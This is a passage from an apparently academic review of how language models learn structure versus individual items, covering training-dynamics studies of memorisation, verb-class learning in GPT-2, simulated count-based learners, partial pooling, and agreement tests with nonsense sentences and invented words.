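The model's predictions worsened less for real words than for the points between them. After a real M word, the probability of N words declined late in training but stayed above the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five categories. The loss of structure between words therefore doesn't mean the model lost its categories altogether.

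A second language allowed a more direct test of memorisation. It had six categories of ten words, and every sentence contained words from A, B, C, D and E in that order, with a word from U at the beginning or the end. A model with no knowledge needs 6 log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits to encode a sentence. A model that knows the grammar perfectly needs

log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits

because there are two possible positions for U and ten choices for each word. That is a saving of 14.51 bits. A larger saving on training sentences is only possible if the model knows something about which sentences were in the training set.

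At first, the reductions in the number of bits needed to encode training sentences and new ones grew together towards 14.51 bits. The smallest model stayed near that figure. The larger models came to encode training sentences in fewer bits than the grammar allows, while needing more bits than before for new sentences. By the end, the largest model assigned a higher probability to nearly all the tested training sentences than to the new ones. These results held in three separate runs. Wang and colleagues contrast them with Morris and colleagues' account, in which a model memorises until its capacity is full and only then begins to generalise.

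The design makes the harm to predictions of new sentences much easier to see than the memorisation. The training set contains half of the 100,000 possible combinations of A to E, so knowing which half would reduce the average loss by only one more bit per sentence, whereas the loss on new sentences has no upper limit. Most of the gap in the largest model must therefore come from wrongly treating new sentences as impossible.

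The late stage also required a lot of repetition. With 8,000 training sentences and 64 per step, one pass through the first language takes 125 steps, so the models had made about two and a half passes by step 300 and 4,000 passes by the end. Training on the second language took 128 passes, and each combination of A to E appeared 20 times per pass, with different U words. Wang and colleagues also left out dropout and weight decay, which are both commonly used to limit overfitting. More training does not always damage generalisation, since Murty and colleagues' models learned the hierarchical rule only after very long training. But TRACE's models made 500 passes, and their nearly perfect exact matches are what one would expect from Wang and colleagues' late stage.

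### Expert routing in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report the reverse order for a large model. They studied OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The experts that a text passes through from layer to layer form its pathway, and two pathways are similar if few changes turn one into the other. If one text uses experts 4, 17 and 9 in three successive layers and another uses 4, 17 and 30, their pathways are one change apart.

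Li, Fan and Zhou compared ten checkpoints, using 10,000 training texts and 10,000 test questions in each of four fields: mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after many texts were memorised, and mathematics and code required more memorised texts than the other two fields. Meanwhile, the pathways of different memorised texts became more alike. The researchers interpret this as a transition from storing instances to sharing structure, and as a form of grokking that happens at different times for different groups of texts.

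Their criterion for memorisation doesn't require the model to have seen the text. OLMoE trains on most of its data only once, and the researchers acknowledge that the loss on a text can settle before the model trains on it. In that case the low loss must come from what the model learned from other texts, which is generalisation by most definitions.

They also grouped the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, which guarantees a sudden jump in each group's accuracy. The model must have got every question in the sixth checkpoint's group wrong at the fifth, so the group's accuracy goes from zero to 100 per cent between the two. The delay between low training loss and correct answers doesn't follow from the grouping in the same way, but loss and accuracy measure performance on different tasks. Predicting the next word of a mathematical text is easier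 than solving a problem, so a model that improved steadily at both could still reach low loss before it answered correctly.

The pathways are better evidence, since they show that different texts come to use more of the same parts of the model while their loss stays nearly constant. This would support abstraction if texts with a common structure converged more than unrelated ones, but the distances between pathways would also fall if all texts moved towards the same popular experts.

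### Whether the results conflict

| Study | Models | Passes over the data | What counts as memorisation | Reported order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pythia, OLMo-2 | about one | agreement with n-gram counts | n-gram agreement peaks, then quiz accuracy jumps |
| Conklin and colleagues | mainly OLMo-2 | about one | not measured | expansion, then compression in larger models |
| Li, Fan and Zhou | OLMoE | about one | low and stable loss on a text | low loss, then higher benchmark scores |
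| Wang and colleagues | one to four layers, artificial text | 128 to 4,000 | training sentences cheaper than the grammar allows | categories, then particular sentences |

The studies use "memorisation" and "generalisation" to mean different things, which is why they seem to disagree about which comes first. Only Wang and colleagues compare texts that a model has trained on with equivalent texts that it has not. By their standard, a model is generalising if the common word sequences it learns in its first pass help it predict new text. The expansion phase in Pythia and the low losses in OLMoE could therefore both belong to the early stage that Wang and colleagues describe. Their late stage begins after far more repetition than most text in a large training corpus receives, so the other studies would not be expected to show it.

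Showing a real conflict would require the same measurement on both kinds of model. All the Pythia models were trained on the same texts in the same order, so researchers could compare how well a model at a given checkpoint predicts passages it has just trained on with how well it predicts passages it is about to train on. If Li and colleagues' expansion is a period of memorisation in Wang and colleagues' sense, the gap should widen during the expansion and stop growing once compression begins. If the gap stays close to zero, the expansion consists almost entirely of learning that carries over to new text.

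## Whether word classes or individual words are learned first

Researchers can make a narrower comparison with verbs than with whole texts. In a model trained on natural text, they can measure on one scale how strongly it distinguishes "give" from "sell" and how strongly it distinguishes both from "go", then record which difference appears first. Jian and Manning did this with GPT-2 small and concluded that abstraction drives its learning. In August 2026, Houghton and Kapatsinski replied with simulated learners that have no word classes but can still appear to learn classes first.

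### Verb classes in GPT-2 small

Jian and Manning took four classes from Beth Levin's 1993 catalogue of English verbs: 35 verbs of giving, such as "sell" and "grant", 36 verbs of motion, such as "walk" and "sail", 16 reciprocal verbs, such as "collaborate" and "meet", and 15 verbs like "spray" and "load". They collected natural sentences containing each verb. At every checkpoint, they gave GPT-2 the opening of each sentence and recorded the probability of every possible next token. After "The bank sold the land to", a recipient is likely to follow, and after "The family walked to", a destination.

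To compare the predictions after two verbs, they used Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of next-word probabilities, then

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

where H is entropy, −Σ p log p. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical, and reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, if they have no possible next word in common. Suppose "teacher" follows "give" three times in four and "buyer" follows it otherwise, while "sell" has the opposite preference. The divergence between the two verbs is then 0.13.

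The class measure tests whether a verb's predictions are closer to those of its own class than to those of the opposite class. For example, the researchers compared the divergences of "sell" from the other verbs of giving with its divergences from the verbs of motion. They used a Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the values' ranks, and recorded the share of verbs that passed. The item measure is the average divergence between verbs of the same class. It rises when GPT-2 begins to predict different words after "sell" and "grant".

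For verbs of giving and verbs of motion, the class difference appeared about 50 steps before differences between verbs within each class. For the other two classes, both appeared at about the same time. Differences between individual verbs did not appear first in any class, although a learner that starts with individual verbs should show them first.

Fifty steps is a very short gap in a run of 400,000. The 450 checkpoints would be almost 900 steps apart if they were evenly spaced, so they must be much denser early in training, but the gap may still span only one or two of them. Houghton and Kapatsinski also note that the original study identified these onsets by eye from plotted curves, without a formal threshold.

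The early class difference may not depend on the verbs, either. Verbs of giving usually have an object before "to", as in "sold the land to", while verbs of motion usually don't. A model could separate the two groups using the noun before "to", even if it had learned nothing about "sell" or "walk". When Houghton and Kapatsinski checked the starting state of a transformer, they used one template for all 71 verbs, "They … to the", because separate templates would make the classes differ. Running GPT-2's early checkpoints on a shared template would show how much of the class difference remains.

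To check that the order did not simply come from the training text, Jian and Manning built a baseline by counting the words that occur with each verb in the same corpus. They added a small constant, k, to every count so that no word had zero probability. In this baseline, individual verbs diverged before the classes did. They took the contrast as evidence that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction that counting lacks.

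### Constructions in sequence

In a second experiment, Jian and Manning looked at two other kinds of structure, transitivity (whether a verb needs an object) and relative clauses. In "The person that the lawyer talked with", "the person" is already the object of "with", so the next word might be "left". In "The person thinks that the lawyer talked with", "with" still needs an object, so a noun phrase has to follow.

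Here the item measure was the average divergence between the two members of such a pair. The class measure for relative clauses was the share of verbs for which the model's predictions in one clause type were closer to its predictions for other verbs in that type than to its predictions in the other type. The two measures rose together, so as soon as the structure began to affect predictions for particular verbs, it affected them in similar ways.

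GPT-2 learned relative clauses earlier for some verbs than for others. The median onset was step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for verbs of giving, a highly significant difference. Jian and Manning conclude that the model learns the structure separately for each class. However, the test sentences with verbs of giving were also longer. They included an object, as in "The person that the bank sold the land to", while the reciprocal sentences did not, as in "The person that the lawyer talked with". The extra noun phrase might account for some of the delay.

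In the results for relative clauses, the two sentence types separated at the beginning of training, before the model was likely to have learned any syntax. Jian and Manning traced this to "thinks", which occurred in all the plain sentences and in none of the relative clauses. When they alternated it with eight other verbs, such as "believes" and "claims", the early separation disappeared. All the relative clauses still began with "The person that", so the class measure could partly reflect a response to that string.

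The order of learning was the same across three runs with different random seeds. Transitivity emerged before step 100, the verb classes after step 100, and relative clauses around step 1,000 or later. The training text and objective did not change over this period, so Jian and Manning attribute the sequence to changes inside the model. They compare it with theories of child language in which complex structures build on simpler ones, but acknowledge that the model may simply learn the more frequent constructions first.

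The study covers one architecture and one language. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) give some reason to expect similar curves in other models. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, they examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, including two architectures other than the transformer, and found highly consistent changes in next-word behaviour during training. But they compared predictions over more than 110,000 tokens of English, and such a broad comparison could easily miss a difference of 50 steps between two measures for verbs.

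### Learners without classes

Houghton and Kapatsinski asked whether a learner needs classes to produce the class-first order. Their simulated learners estimate the predictions for each verb only from that verb's occurrences, so what they learn about "sell" doesn't affect their predictions for "grant".

The simulations used a vocabulary of 1,000 words and two verb classes, one with 35 verbs and the other with 36. Each verb had 50 preferred next words. In one setting, all verbs shared 10 of these, verbs of the same class shared another 25, and the remaining 15 were unique to the verb as far as possible. The researchers varied how many preferred words the verbs shared and how strong and uneven the preferences were. They ran each of the resulting 108 settings 50 times.

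They also formally defined the class onset as the first point at which at least 10 per cent of verbs pass the Mann-Whitney test. They defined the item onset as the point at which the average divergence within classes passes 0.01 and stays above it for three measurements in a row.

The first learner has no noise. It begins with equal probabilities for all words and moves smoothly towards each verb's true probabilities:

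estimate = (1 − α) × equal probabilities + α × true probabilities

As α rises from 0 to 1, the learner goes from having learned nothing to having learned everything. The class onset came first in 85 per cent of the 5,400 runs and the item onset in 12 per cent, while the remaining runs had no detectable order. The exceptions occurred where classes shared few words of their own and preferences were very uneven. In the most difficult combination of the two, the class onset came first in only 3 per cent of runs.

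The second learner counts words as it meets them and smooths the counts:

estimate for word t = (count of t + k) / (n + kV)

Here n is the number of times the verb has occurred, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The constant k works like k imaginary occurrences of every word, so the larger k is, the less a few real observations change the estimate. The table gives the percentage of runs with each order.

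| k | Class first | Item first | Same point | No order detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 70.3 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 2.8 |

The learner never combines data from different verbs. The rows differ only in how sensitive it is to single observations, and this difference is enough to reverse the order.

Houghton and Kapatsinski attribute the reversal to a difference in how the two onsets are defined. The class onset depends on the relative sizes of the divergences, so it can occur when all of them are tiny, provided those between classes are consistently larger than those within them. The item onset requires the divergence to reach a fixed size. Smoothing shrinks every divergence, which delays the item onset much more than the class onset.

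### Three verbs and four nouns

In a small example of this mechanism, a learner sees the verbs "give", "sell" and "go", and the only possible next words are "teacher", "buyer", "town" and "station". The first time each verb occurs, "give" is followed by "teacher", "sell" by "buyer" and "go" by "town". After four occurrences of each verb, "give" has been followed by "teacher" three times and "buyer" once, "sell" by "buyer" three times and "teacher" once, and "go" by "town" three times and "station" once. After twelve occurrences of each, the proportions are the same as after four.

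With k = 0.1, the estimate for "teacher" after the first occurrence of "give" is 1.1 / 1.4, or 79 per cent. With k = 10, it is 11 / 41, or 27 per cent, only slightly above the initial 25 per cent. The divergences follow from these estimates. By symmetry, "go" is equally far from "give" and "sell".

| k | Occurrences of each verb | "give" and "sell" | "go" and either of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
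| 0.1 | 1 | 0.348 | 0.348 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.113 | 0.514 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 0.124 | 0.613 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.0109 | 0.0311 |

Here, the class onset is the first row in which "give" and "sell" are closer to each other than to "go", and the item onset is the first row in which "give" and "sell" are more than 0.01 apart. With k = 0.1, the item onset comes at one occurrence and the class onset at four. With k = 10 and the same data, the class onset still comes at four occurrences, but the item onset comes at twelve.

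The threshold matters as well. If the item onset required a divergence of only 0.001, both onsets would come at four occurrences for k = 10. Houghton and Kapatsinski tried 25 combinations of thresholds and the order never changed, but they tested only two settings, the noiseless learner with a strong class signal and the smoothed learner with k = 0.001. Both are far from the point where the order reverses, so the check is weak evidence about the settings in between.

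Replacing the fixed threshold with a second rank test would make the comparison fairer. For example, researchers could divide the sentences with "sell" into two halves and test whether predictions for the halves are closer to each other than to predictions for "grant". But the order in which a model passes the two tests would still not show whether it learns word classes before individual words. A learner that estimates probabilities from a limited sample needs fewer observations to detect a large difference than a small one. Verbs from different classes usually differ more than verbs from the same class, so even a learner that treats every verb separately would tend to pass the class test first.

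Jian and Manning also report that divergence stays near zero before each construction emerges, which they take as evidence against gradual memorisation. The same arithmetic weakens this argument, because small differences in probability produce very small divergences. If the noiseless learner has the preferences in this example, the divergence between "give" and "sell" is 0.0023 when α is 0.1 and 0.0084 when α is 0.2. Doubling α nearly quadruples the divergence, so a learner that progresses at a steady rate will seem to learn nothing at first and then to change quickly.

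### Whether the simulations match the original baseline

The smoothed learner was meant to explain why the original baseline, which used k = 0.5, showed item differences first. At that value, the learner showed no consistent order. It reproduced the baseline's order reliably only when k was 0.1 or less.

Equal values of k need not mean equal smoothing, because the total number of imaginary occurrences is k times the vocabulary size. With 1,000 words and k = 0.5 it is 500. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so if the original baseline used all of them, the total was about 25,000. This heavier smoothing should delay the item onset. As a rough calculation, suppose two verbs have each occurred n times, and no next word has occurred twice. With k = 0.5 their divergence is

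D = 0.26 n / (n + kV)

and it passes 0.01 after about 20 occurrences of each verb in the simulation's vocabulary, but only after about 1,000 in GPT-2's. The simulation therefore seems to predict that the original baseline should have shown classes first, which is the opposite of what Jian and Manning found.

Differences in verb frequency could explain part of this, because smoothing can create differences within a class when some verbs are much more common than others. With 25,000 imaginary occurrences, the estimates for a verb that has occurred 25,000 times are about halfway from their starting point to the true probabilities, while those for a verb that has occurred 25 times have barely moved. The two sets of estimates would be far apart even if exactly the same words tended to follow both verbs.

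Houghton and Kapatsinski ran a version with unequal frequencies, and the order reversed at a k of about 3 to 5. With 1,000 words, that amounts to 3,000 to 5,000 imaginary occurrences, which is closer to 25,000 but still well below it. Real text also differs from the simulation in other ways, such as the large share of sentences in which "to" is followed by "the". The simulations show that a count-based learner can produce either order, but they don't explain why this baseline produced the one it did. Recomputing the baseline from the original corpus with a range of values for k would show whether its order also reverses, and at what value.

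A similar check on GPT-2 may be easier than Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest in their reply. They say they could not calibrate their thresholds on the original curves because the intermediate checkpoints are not public, but Jian and Manning list the GPT-2 checkpoints as freely available to download. Jian and Manning do not seem to have published an answer to the reply.

### What kind of learner GPT-2 is

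Houghton and Kapatsinski's reply shows that the order of the two onsets is not enough to identify an abstraction-first learner. They don't claim that GPT-2 learns each verb separately, and the reply doesn't show it. The only transformer they examined was a 125-million-weight version of OPT, at its first checkpoint, to confirm that a model starts with nearly equal probabilities for all words. The OPT model did, and its average divergence was 0.0074 both within and between classes.

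GPT-2 uses the same weights for every verb, so training on "sell" can change its predictions for "grant". Measuring whether this happens, and how much, is more informative than finding which curve rises first. Houghton and Kapatsinski call their simulated learners pure exemplar models, but unlike most exemplar models, these learners can't use sentences with one verb to predict what follows another. An exemplar model of the kind Ambridge originally defended handles a new case by its similarity to stored ones, so it could use sentences with "sell" to predict what follows a rare verb like "bequeath".

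### Pooling evidence across contexts

Statisticians have a standard method for estimating something from both its own data and its group. Called partial pooling, it sets

estimate = w × average for the context itself + (1 − w) × average for its group

w = (n / σ²) / (n / σ² + 1 / τ²)

where n is the number of observations of the context, σ² is how much those observations vary, and τ² is how much contexts in the group differ from one another. A context with little data relies mainly on its group, and one with plenty relies mainly on itself. If the members of the group differ greatly, the group is a poor guide and its weight falls.

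For example, suppose σ² is four times τ², so that w = n / (n + 4), and the next noun after verbs of giving refers to a person 80 per cent of the time. If a learner has seen "bequeath" once, followed by "museum", the verb's own average is zero, but with w = 0.2 the estimate is 64 per cent. After 36 occurrences, a quarter of them followed by a noun for a person, w is 0.9 and the estimate is 30.5 per cent.

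Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, tested whether GPT-2 behaves in this way. One reason to doubt it was that the word order large models produce in phrases such as "bread and butter" depends on the particular phrase, not on general preferences. He took a GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text and trained it further on an artificial language. Each string had three symbols: one of 110 new symbols, then X or Y, then A or B. Ten of the new symbols occurred only before one of the middle symbols, and the other hundred only before the other. The first and middle symbols both affected the chance that the string would end in A.

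He generated 50 datasets of 1,000 strings each, in which a few first symbols were very common and most were rare. After every training pass, he compared GPT-2's predictions with those of hierarchical regression, a statistical model that uses partial pooling.

After one pass, GPT-2 had learned the effect of X and Y, but it treated all strings with the same middle symbol alike. By pass 20 it distinguished them by their first symbols. The group's influence fell with training, though some remained after 50 passes. Like the regression, GPT-2 relied more on the group when a context was rare, when contexts in the group behaved alike, and when the group had many members. GPT-2 matched the regression most closely at pass 11, when its estimates were also closest to the true probabilities. Later passes made its estimates worse because it relied too heavily on the few observations of each rare context.

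Wang and colleagues' small transformers learned in the same general order. A similar limit applies here, because most large models make about one pass over their data. Kapatsinski argues that a larger corpus generated from his grammar would have the same effect as repeated passes. That is true of a language in which only the first two symbols matter, but a larger natural corpus mostly adds new sentences.

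The groups in this experiment are also much easier to learn than verb classes. Each group is marked by a symbol, X or Y, which comes immediately before the one GPT-2 has to predict and occurs far more often than any single symbol before it. No such symbol marks "give" and "sell" as verbs of giving, so a model has to discover that they belong together. GPT-2 may have learned the group first only because it learns to use one previous symbol before it learns to use two. It still learned the group first when A, B, X and Y were also new symbols, although it then needed 7 to 10 passes to learn that X and Y mattered.

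Houghton and Kapatsinski cite this work as a reason to think that transformers behave like their learner with a high k, since pooling also suppresses the noise in single observations. The analogy is only partial, because a high k pulls the predictions for "bequeath" towards equal probabilities for all words without using data from other verbs, whereas partial pooling pulls them towards the average for verbs of giving. Partial pooling therefore requires sharing information between verbs, which the simulated learners don't do. If GPT-2 pools across verb classes as it does across groups of symbols, it learns differently from the simulated learners, even if they all produce the same order of onsets.

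Pooling doesn't settle whether a model stores abstractions or exemplars. Houghton and Kapatsinski point out that pooling can follow from the geometry of hidden states, with no separate representation of the class. If the states for "bequeath" lie near those for "give", training that changes predictions after one word will tend to change them after the other. An exemplar model with a good measure of similarity would behave in much the same way.

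### Whether class and item knowledge can be separated

Houghton and Kapatsinski also question the comparison between learning words and learning their classes. In their view, knowing a word includes knowing its class, so the two kinds of knowledge may not be clearly separable in a network where many weights jointly encode each word.

Researchers can always divide predictions into a class-level part and an item-specific part. In the example with four nouns, "give" leads to "teacher" 75 per cent of the time and "buyer" 25 per cent, and "sell" has the reverse. The average for each noun is 50 per cent, and each verb differs from it by 25 points. We can call the average class-level and the differences item-specific, but we calculated the average ourselves from a learner that stored only counts for each verb. So the fact that we can split a model's predictions or vectors into a shared part and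 an individual part is no evidence that the model stores them separately.

Researchers could test whether a network's knowledge of verb classes is separable from its knowledge of individual verbs by finding the direction in the hidden states that distinguishes verbs of giving from verbs of motion, removing it, and seeing how the predictions change. If GPT-2 stopped predicting recipients but still predicted the patterns specific to "sell" and "grant", the two kinds of knowledge would be separable to that extent. If both kinds of prediction got worse together, the argument for inseparability would be stronger. The outcome might differ between layers or checkpoints, and the simulations can't be used to predict it because they have no hidden states.

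### From next-word predictions to sentence vectors

The divergences come from GPT-2's output, but they also bear on its hidden states. If h is the last token's hidden state at the last layer, the model computes

p(next word) = softmax(Wh)

where W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Two sentence openings can lead to different predictions only if their hidden states differ. When predictions after "sold the land to" and "walked to" have separated, the hidden states at "to" must already carry the difference. The onset in the output is therefore the latest point at which the information can have appeared. It may have been present earlier in a middle layer, or in directions that hardly affected the probabilities, where a probe might find it.

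But those hidden states come from the middle of a sentence. At "to", the model has to predict whether a person or a place comes next. That distinction matters much less at the full stop, so a class difference at "to" may fade by the end of the sentence, and averaging over all tokens would dilute it. Jian and Manning call for work on how representations change to produce the behaviour they measured.

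Researchers could record hidden states at "to" and at the full stop at every checkpoint, then apply the class and item measures to the distances between them. The sentences would need the same template and nouns, so that only the verbs differed. If researchers inferred which was learned first from the order of the resulting curves, the method would have the same weakness as it does for predictions. To show that knowledge is shared across verbs, they would have to train models on data in which certain verbs never appeared before "to", and check whether the hidden states for those verbs still moved towards those for the rest of their class.

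## Tests with invented words, rare phrases and edited training text

A model can often complete a familiar sentence from stored items alone. To find evidence of shared structure, researchers therefore try to make those items useless. They can change the test, for example by replacing the words of a sentence with random ones of the same grammatical kind. They can also change the training text by deleting every example of a construction and training a new model on what remains. If the model still behaves correctly, it must be using something it learned from other words or sentences. Most of the studies below tested fully trained models, but researchers have tracked structural priming across training checkpoints.

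### Agreement in meaningless sentences

A model can choose the right verb form without using grammar. In "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark", an example from *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), the model only needs to know that dogs bark and parks don't. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues removed such clues. They took sentences in which at least three words separate two words that must agree, and replaced every content word with a random one of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". A model passed if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find".

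They trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time, on Wikipedia text in four languages and compared them with a model based on counts of strings of up to five words. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

| Language | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | Word counts, original | Word counts, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
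| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 63.4 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 73.5 | 56.8 |

The LSTMs' accuracy fell by between 7 and 14 points on nonsense sentences but stayed far above that of the word counts. The English average combines results from 41 original sentences of two types. Where a clause separated the subject from its verb, accuracy fell from 89.6 to 68.7 per cent. For two verbs joined by a conjunction, it rose from 67.5 to 82.5 per cent, probably because some of the original sentences were ambiguous. The LSTM's agreement across a clause therefore depended on familiar words much more than the average suggests.

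*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), by Gulordava's co-author Marco Baroni, discusses another objection, that the networks may just give every verb the number of the first noun in the sentence. But a model that did this for any noun would still have class-level knowledge, because it would need to know which nouns are singular. Nonsense sentences can rule out stored word combinations, but not show which general rule a model has learned. To find that out, researchers need sentences for which the rules give different answers, like the questions about unicorns in Murty and colleagues' experiments.

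Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, made the test harder by generating 10,000 nonsense sentences for each of nine templates and giving any noun between the subject and verb the opposite number to the subject. In "The passion that identifies the sellers binds", for example, the plural "sellers" might lead BERT to choose "bind". BERT did well on most templates without an intervening noun but fell close to chance on those with one. When the sentences were meaningful, it was fairly accurate on all nine templates.

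In these difficult templates, the subject is always the first noun and the misleading noun is always the one nearest the verb. A model that always made the verb agree with the first noun would score 100 per cent, and one that always used the nearest noun would score zero. A score near 50 suggests that the two cues competed, or that BERT was guessing.

Lasri and colleagues then took natural sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word at a time. In several templates with an intervening noun, changing words close to the verb made BERT considerably worse at agreement, even when those words belonged to a different clause and were irrelevant to agreement. BERT also did better on many of the Wikipedia sentences, which came from its training text, than on meaningful sentences written for the test. The researchers take this as a sign of memorisation, but the two sets differ in their wording, so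 natural sentences from outside the training text would be a better comparison.

Both models date from 2018, so later models may score higher. Both studies tested finished models, but the method needs only output probabilities, so it would be easy to apply to checkpoints. The gap between scores on ordinary and nonsense sentences would then be more informative than either set of scores alone. If the gap narrowed during training, the model would be coming to depend less on particular words.

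### How often a model has met a verb

A model with a perfect rule of agreement would apply it equally well to rare and common verbs. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They trained their own versions of BERT on Wikipedia so that they knew how often each word had occurred. They then combined 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames into about 7.5 million nonsense sentences, such as "The cities of chaperones play a long history".

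BERT chose the wrong verb form in 3.2 per cent of natural sentences and 16.8 per cent of nonsense ones. In the nonsense sentences, its error rate was 15.6 per cent for subject–verb pairs that had occurred together in training and 17.6 per cent for pairs that had not. A learner that chose the more frequent pair would have been wrong 41.2 and 50 per cent of the time, respectively. This is good evidence that BERT did not depend on stored pairs. BERT may have done so much better here than on Lasri and colleagues' nonsense sentences because Wei and colleagues changed only the subject and verb and did not always put a misleading noun between them.

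Errors were nonetheless more common with rare verbs. To test whether frequency was the cause, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence with any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, then put some back so that each singular and plural form occurred a set number of times. They trained a new BERT for each of nine frequencies between 1 and 10,000. Errors fell steadily as the frequency rose.

Probing suggested that much of the observed error arose because BERT's hidden states for rare verb forms often didn't show whether the form was singular or plural. BERT seemed to have a general rule but lacked the facts about individual words needed to apply it. It began to infer whether a verb form was singular or plural only after 10 to 100 examples.

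A different problem arose when one form of a verb was much more common than the other. "Combat", which is also a noun, occurred 102 times as often as "combats". In such cases BERT tended to choose the common form even where the subject required the rare one. For two forms v and v′ in a context c,

p(v | c) / p(v′ | c) = [p(c | v) / p(c | v′)] × [p(v) / p(v′)]

Suppose a model treats a context with a singular subject as 50 times more likely with "combats" than with "combat". The overall ratio is then 50/102, or about 0.49, so the model prefers the wrong form. A learner that had learned the grammar well would avoid this error, because the noun "combat" can almost never occur in that position, and the first factor would be far greater than 102.

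When Wei and colleagues varied the ratio between the two forms directly, the errors changed but the probes' accuracy did not. The hidden states still encoded the verb's number, but BERT produced the more common form anyway. Class-level and item-specific knowledge can therefore coexist in one model and conflict in the choice of a single word. The probes can't show whether BERT had the rule and overrode it or had no rule for such cases, and Wei and colleagues leave the question open.

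These models had also finished training, so the nine frequencies don't correspond to nine moments in the learning of a verb. A checkpoint at which BERT had been trained on a verb only ten times would also have learned much less about everything else. BERT also processed each occurrence in the text more than once. Wei and colleagues trained for 4 million updates on 2.3 billion tokens, which would be about 17 passes over the text even at only 10,000 tokens per update.

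### Giving a model a new word

Researchers can also introduce a new word and test how the model uses it. Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky gave BERT pairs of sentences such as "I saw a wug run" and "that book was very dax!", and adjusted only the vectors for the two new words. BERT passed if it then gave "wug" a higher probability than "dax" in "they can find the ___", and the reverse in "it is quite ___ of you". BERT did better than chance overall, although the test sentences shared no words with the training pairs apart from the new ones.

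Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, tracked how the vectors for new words moved during training. They reduced BERT's word vectors to two dimensions and compared the new words with 500 known words from each category. The vector for "wug" moved towards the known nouns and the vector for "dax" towards the known adjectives. The researchers then created new words without training. They picked random points from the area that a category occupies in the two dimensions, converted each point back into a full vector, and gave it to BERT as a new word. Accuracy ranged from 70 per cent for distinguishing adjectives from verbs to 93 per cent for distinguishing adjectives from adverbs, where chance is 50 per cent.

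BERT therefore treated a vector as a noun if it lay in the right area, even though the vector belonged to no word BERT had been trained on. Misra and Kim call this abstraction via exemplars, because the areas consist of known words and BERT needs no explicit category label. They present it as a middle way between Ambridge's original account and accounts that rely on stored categories.

The result gives less support to Ambridge's original account than the name suggests. Each known noun is represented by a single vector that summarises every context in which the word occurred, not by stored sentences, and BERT's other weights must already respond in similar ways to the whole area these vectors occupy. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of response at points between known words early in the training of their tiny models, but it later disappeared. Testing random points at successive checkpoints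 would show whether large models go through the same change. Misra and Kim tracked only the new vectors in a fully trained BERT, so their curves show how a trained model learns a word, not how it acquired the categories.

### Stored phrases

Common phrases are a good place to look for item-specific knowledge. English speakers say "bread and butter" far more often than "butter and bread". They might do this because they have heard the phrase or because of general preferences, such as putting the shorter word first. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, cite evidence that people rely on general preferences when ordering the words in rare phrases and on experience for common ones.

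Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, asked the same question about large language models, comparing the influence of the order observed in text with that of abstract ordering preferences for pairs such as "radio and television". *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the 2025 study found corpus statistics to be the main influence. It also reports that the strength of a model's preference can be partly recovered from its middle and later layers, and that altering the hidden states changes which order the model prefers.

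A learner that uses partial pooling has general preferences but still follows the counts for common phrases, so models that follow those counts may also have them. Pairs of words that never occur together in the training text reveal more, because only general preferences can help there. Testing a finished model on either kind of phrase doesn't show whether the counts or the general preferences influenced it first.

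Houghton, Zhou and Pluth looked for stored phrases in models' hidden states. The hidden state for "up" in "pick up" should resemble that of an ordinary preposition less if the model stores the phrase as a unit than if it builds the phrase from its parts each time. They trained a probe on each layer to distinguish 1,000 occurrences of the preposition "up" from 1,000 other tokens in the same sentences, then applied it to "up" after various verbs. They used OLMo-3 7B and three smaller models that they had trained on 150 million tokens, a little under half the number of words they estimate a college student has experienced.

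They recorded how frequent each phrase was, and also how predictable "up" was after the verb:

predictability = log(count of verb + "up" / count of verb without "up")

Two phrases can be equally frequent but differ in predictability. If a verb occurs 1,000 times and "up" follows it 800 times, the predictability is log 4, or about 1.4. If another verb occurs 100,000 times and "up" also follows it 800 times, the predictability is about −4.8.

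In all four models, the probe's score for "up" fell as phrases became more frequent and more predictable. But "up" also has an unusual meaning in many common phrases, such as "give up", which might also explain the lower scores. The researchers therefore trained new probes to also recognise "up" inside words such as "cup" and "puppy". Frequency had the same effect in all four models, but predictability had no effect in the smallest model, lowered the score in the next, raised it in the third, and lowered it in OLMo-3.

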